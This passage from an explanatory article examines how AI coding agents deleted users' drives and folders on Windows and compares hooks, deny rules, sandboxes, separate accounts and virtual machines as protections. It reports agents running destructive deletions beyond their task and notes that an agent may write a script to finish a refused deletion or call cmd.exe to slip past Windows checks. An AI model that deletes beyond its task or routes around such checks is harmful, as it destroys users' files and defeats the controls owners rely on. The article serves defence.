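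The other likely cause, a variable that Bash emptied before PowerShell started, is no easier to catch. By default, auto mode blocks a forced recursive delete if the classifier can't determine what the variable in it contains. In the earlier example, however, the command sets `$build` to an ordinary project folder just before the deletion, so the target looks clear. Claude Code also refuses to run any `Remove-Item` whose target ends in `\*`, even with the flag, but Anthropic describes that rule as part of the PowerShell tool and doesn't say whether it covers PowerShell started from Git Bash.

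Manual approval probably would not have prevented the deletion either. Cook would have seen a command that named one folder, perhaps hours into a session. By that stage, the paid testers caught only about one in 20 plainly dangerous commands.

Cherny's advice is still sound, because auto mode adds a check that the flag removes. Whether auto mode would have stopped this deletion depends on the command and on what Cook had asked for. The classifier bases its decision mostly on these, and a session transcript would normally contain both. If Cook's transcript survived, Anthropic could run the command through auto mode several times and count how often it was blocked. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

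## Setting limits that do not depend on the model

Cook's remedy was a hook that refuses `rmdir` in certain directories. A hook applies the same rule every time, whereas auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. But a hook checks only the text of the command, and in the accidents that most resemble Cook's, the text named a harmless folder. Limits set by Windows or by a virtual machine apply to the deletion itself, however the command is written.

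### How a hook refuses a command

Before Claude Code runs a command, it runs any script the user has attached to its `PreToolUse` event. The script receives a description of the pending action, including the full command, in JSON, a structured text format. If the script returns the decision `"deny"` and a reason, Claude Code drops the command and passes the reason to the model, which can try something else. A script can also block an action by ending with exit code 2, as in Anthropic's example for protecting chosen files. Anthropic notes that a script that ends normally and prints nothing doesn't approve the command, which still goes through the usual permission checks.

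The skip-permissions flag removes most of those later checks but leaves hooks in place. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, Claude Code runs hooks before it checks the permission mode, so a command that a hook blocks stays blocked with the flag on. Cook could therefore have had this protection and still run his sessions unattended.

Anthropic's example hook refuses any command that contains `rm -rf`, but it protects a Windows PC less than a user might expect. Its settings run the script only for `rm` commands sent through the Bash tool, so it doesn't check commands sent through Claude Code's PowerShell tool. To cover those, the user has to change the tool setting to `Bash|PowerShell` and remove the `if` condition that limits the script to `rm`. The script also matches only the text `rm -rf`, so it misses `rmdir /s /q` and `Remove-Item -Recurse`. And it needs `jq`, a small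 program for reading JSON that doesn't come with Windows. Without `jq`, the script checks an empty command and lets the deletion run. The user can test the hook by asking the agent to run `rm -rf no-such-folder`, which deletes nothing but which the hook should refuse.

Anthropic recommends a deny rule rather than a hook for a hard limit, because the filter that decides whether a hook runs is only "best-effort". A deny rule is a line in the settings that names commands to refuse, and it works in every permission mode. On Windows, a rule such as `PowerShell(cmd *)` should stop the agent from passing commands from PowerShell to cmd.exe, and so prevent the quoting error that has emptied several drives. It would also block some legitimate commands. Deny rules match the command as written, so they are better at banning a whole kind of command than at protecting one folder.

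With prompts off, the agent can edit Claude Code's own settings folder without asking, and could in principle change a hook stored there. On 30 October, Anthropic added a setting called `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, but it covers only Claude Code's file-editing tools, so a shell command can still delete files anywhere.

### One rule and five commands

Suppose the project is in `C:\work\app`. A hook could apply this rule:

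```
for each shell command the agent wants to run:
    if the command deletes folders recursively:
        work out every target
        if any target is unclear: refuse
        for each target:
            if it is a drive root: refuse
            if it is a user's folder, or contains one: refuse
            if it is not inside C:\work\app: refuse
    otherwise: give no decision
```

The hard part is to "work out every target". The easy method matches the text of each path as it appears in the command. The more careful method finds the final path by applying each shell's quoting rules, filling in variables and following junctions, and only then compares it with the project folder. The two methods give different results for the third and fourth of these five commands, all sent from PowerShell 5.1 while its current folder is on C:.

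| Command | What it deletes | Matching the text | Checking the final path |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force C:\work\app\build` | A build folder | Allows it | Allows it |
| `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q C:\Users\Ana"` | Ana's user folder | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force C:\work\app\..\..\Users\Ana` | Ana's user folder | Allows it | Refuses it |
| `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\work\app\old build\""` | Everything it can on the C: drive | Allows it | Refuses it |
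| `python cleanup.py` | Whatever the script deletes | Allows it | Allows it |

The third command begins with the project's path, but each `..` moves up one folder, and two of them lead to the drive root. People rarely type such paths, but scripts that join pieces of paths produce them fairly often.

The fourth is the badly quoted command. A path check can catch this error only if it reproduces how PowerShell and cmd.exe split the line, which varies with the version of PowerShell. It is more practical to refuse every recursive delete that goes through cmd.exe and tell the agent, in the reason for the refusal, to use `Remove-Item` with the full path. If this error wiped Cook's drive, a hook that searched the command's text for protected directories would probably have let it through, because the text named some other folder, whereas a hook that refused every `rmdir` would have stopped it.

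Variables and abbreviations cause similar trouble. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes a report from November 2025 in which Claude Code had created a folder named `~` by mistake. It later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, and the shell replaced `~` with the path of the user's home directory. A rule against deleting unclear targets would block this command, as well as a delete that depends on `$build`. The agent would usually need only one more attempt, with the path written out.

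Neither method works for the fifth command. A hook could open `cleanup.py` and search it for deletions, but the script might read its targets from another file or call a library that does the deleting. The script that destroyed 48,000 live files in September reached them through junctions it encountered while running. An agent may also write a script like this after its `rmdir` is refused, simply to finish the job.

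Some users have asked for a check that works while the command is running. *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a post on Cursor's forum, asks for the software to stop a recursive delete as soon as an error message mentions a path outside the intended folder. *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* asks for much the same thing.

Stopping a deletion when it produces a stream of "access denied" errors is a good idea, because on the C: drive `rmdir` normally produces them in `Program Files` before it reaches `Users`. In the Cursor case of June 2026, 13 minutes passed before the first sign that a watched project folder was gone. Stopping the command within the first minute could have saved most of the user's documents, though not a folder such as `C:\dev`. Users can't add this check with the hooks described here, which run only before or after a command, so the agent software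 would have to include it.

### What Claude Code's fixed checks leave out

Even with prompts off, Claude Code blocks `Remove-Item` from deleting a drive root, a top-level folder or the user's home folder. It applies the same block to `rd`, `rmdir`, `del` and `erase` when PowerShell passes them to cmd.exe. According to Anthropic, the cmd.exe check treats a PowerShell variable that follows ordinary text as empty, so it blocks `cmd /c rd /s /q "C:\$name"`, which would target `C:\` if `$name` were empty.

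However, the list of protected folders is short. It includes `C:\Users\Ana` but not `C:\Users\Ana\Documents`, which is one level down. With the flag on, a plain command to delete Ana's documents would run without a prompt. The flag also turns off a check on recursive deletion of the project folder through PowerShell.

The protection also depends on the shell. Anthropic says Claude Code uses PowerShell when a PC has no Git Bash, but many developers have Git Bash because it comes with Git for Windows. In Bash, the checks cover `rm` and `rmdir`, and they look inside scripts passed to Bash and similar shells. Anthropic doesn't list cmd.exe or PowerShell among those shells, so an agent working in Git Bash might avoid the Windows checks by calling either one. It is hard to say which checks the command had to pass without knowing which shell Cook's agent used.

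Anthropic itself says that the check on `rm` and `rmdir` doesn't replace a control in the operating system.

### A separate Windows account

Shell commands have all the rights of the account that runs them. Freitag showed this by asking an older version of Claude Code to compare a key file inside the project with one outside it. The command read the outside file without a permission prompt. Running the agent under an account with fewer rights limits every command and script the agent starts.

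The owner creates a standard account, without administrator rights, gives it permission to change the project folder, and starts the agent from a terminal opened under that account. This takes perhaps an hour, most of it spent setting up tools, because many programs install for one user only and the new account needs its own logins for Claude Code and Git.

By default, Windows keeps a standard user out of other people's folders. If the agent ran `rmdir /s /q \` from this account, Windows would return "access denied" for everything in `C:\Users\Ana`, and it would block a Python script in the same way. The agent would also have no access to the NAS passwords that Windows had saved for Ana.

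The agent's account can still change the project, and may be able to change much else. Every signed-in account can normally change the contents of a folder created directly under `C:\`, and a second drive such as D: is usually just as open. Cursor's staff, in *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*, sensibly recommend keeping agent work in a folder such as `C:\dev`, but the agent's account could also change any other projects stored there. Typing `icacls C:\dev` shows who has access, and the owner can then remove the permissions the agent doesn't need.

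None of this helps if the user gets tired of access errors and makes the agent's account an administrator. In the "sync" accident, Cursor was running with administrator rights, so the server had no such barrier.

### Sandboxes on Windows

A sandbox can protect files without a second account. The user chooses the folders that the agent's commands may change, and the operating system blocks changes anywhere else. Whether a sandbox is available on Windows depends on the agent software.

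Anthropic's September 2026 manual lists a built-in sandbox for Claude Code on macOS, Linux and WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows, but none for commands that run directly on Windows. OpenAI provides a Windows sandbox for Codex, but users can turn it off by choosing full access, the setting in which most of the July deletions occurred. Cursor's staff said in the first half of 2026 that it had no sandbox isolation on Windows. A later version may have added it, so users should check the current settings. *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* recommends running risky operations on a separate disk, in a virtual machine or in a container, a lighter form of isolation.

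A Claude Code user on Windows who wants the built-in sandbox therefore has to work in WSL2. Installing WSL2, Claude Code and the project's tools takes an hour or two if the project already runs on Linux. Working in WSL2 may not be practical for a Windows desktop program.

WSL2 alone does not keep an agent away from the C: drive, because it normally makes the drive available to Linux programs as `/mnt/c` and lets them start Windows programs, including cmd.exe. The user can turn off both features in WSL2's settings. Docker recounts an October 2025 report by the developer Mike Wolak, whose copy of Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root of an Ubuntu system on WSL2. Protected system files could not be deleted, but the command deleted every file that belonged to the user. Docker doesn't say whether these included files on the Windows drive.

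With the sandbox on, Linux itself would block deletions outside the permitted folders, including those made by a script. But by default Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox. With the skip-permissions flag, that retry needs no approval, so the sandbox protects much less than it seems to. Anyone who uses the flag should turn on Anthropic's strict sandbox mode, which disables the retry. Even then, commands in the sandbox can delete the whole project folder.

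### A virtual machine with a copy of the project

A virtual machine is a second computer that exists in software and has its own disk. If it holds only a copy of the project and shares no folders with the real PC, an agent running inside it can wipe the virtual C: drive without touching the owner's files, whether the cause is a quoting error, a junction or a Python script.

A virtual machine takes longer to set up. Professional editions of Windows include Hyper-V, which can run one, and VirtualBox is a free alternative. Installing a second copy of Windows and the project's tools can take an afternoon and tens of gigabytes. After that, the user can save the machine's state and return to it within minutes of an accident. Users usually move work in and out through Git. The agent sends its changes to a separate branch, and the user reviews them before merging.

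Work that exists only inside the virtual machine is still at risk, and so is anything the agent can reach over the network. If the user copies in a Git login that can delete branches, or a token for a cloud service, the agent can use it as easily as it could on the real PC. A virtual machine would not have protected PocketOS's database, which was in the cloud.

Docker's product, Docker Sandboxes, is quicker to set up. It starts a small virtual machine that can see only the folders the user chooses, and its instructions for a Mac come to four short commands. By default, it refuses to include folders that commonly hold credentials. As its example, Docker uses a command that wiped a Mac user's home directory in December 2025:

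```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and the last item in the command it ran was the home directory. In Docker's virtual machine, the same command would not have affected the real home directory.

Docker describes the possible damage as limited to a workspace that the user can recreate from the source repository, but the user can recreate only work already committed and stored elsewhere. In the basic set-up, the virtual machine works on the real project folder, so a recursive delete would remove any changes made since the last commit and possibly the local Git history. Users can avoid this by giving the machine a separate copy of the folder. Docker also allows read-only folders, which suit reference material but not code that the agent has to edit.

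The virtual machine is worth the afternoon it takes to set up if someone wants to leave an agent running overnight with prompts off. But the separate account takes less effort and gives much of the protection for supervised work on an ordinary PC.

### Whether the block should be built in

Cook reportedly thought the product should come with a permanent block on deleting the operating system. The opposing view is that users who turn the checks off accept the consequences. Claude Code makes this fairly explicit by putting "dangerously" in the flag's name and requiring the user to accept a warning. Docker argues that agents should not run directly on a user's PC at all, but grants that the flag "is named honestly".

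This argument fits some accidents better than others. A person who turns off prompts has agreed to let the agent act without asking, and to some bad decisions. It is less clear that they have agreed to a command that acts on something other than the folder it names. Leaving the prompts on might not have helped them either. A participant in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* pointed out that a reviewer would have to interpret the line exactly as cmd.exe does, "which nobody does mid-task". Wolak had not used the flag and still lost the files. The user in *[Windows] Agent Shell* also calls the problem a fault in Cursor, "not user error", and asks for Cursor to block recursive deletion of drive roots outright.

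Such a refusal would rarely inconvenience anyone, because hardly anyone needs an agent to delete `C:\`. Anthropic had accepted the principle before Cook's accident. In May 2026, its manual said that deleting the root or home directory with `rm` would still trigger a prompt with the flag on, "as a circuit breaker against model error". The company extended its checks to PowerShell and then to cmd.exe.

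Some users want fewer checks. After Cook's loss, Anthropic added a variable called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, which removes the remaining prompt for `rm` and `rmdir` in Bash. Claude Code still blocks `Remove-Item` on a drive root when the variable is set. Anthropic recommends the variable only in isolated environments whose contents the user is prepared to lose. It is useful because the prompt also appears when Claude Code can't fully determine what a command does, so it can interrupt harmless jobs. A stricter check would catch more malformed deletion commands but also cause more of these interruptions.

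Cook had good reason to expect a block on deleting a drive root, but his reported wish to protect the operating system focused on the wrong files. Windows already protects most of its own files, but it doesn't protect a user's documents from programs running under that user's account.

A more useful built-in limit would confine the agent's changes to the project folder unless the user allowed more. Claude Code's sandbox already does roughly this on other operating systems. Bringing it to Windows would protect people like Cook better than a longer list of forbidden commands.
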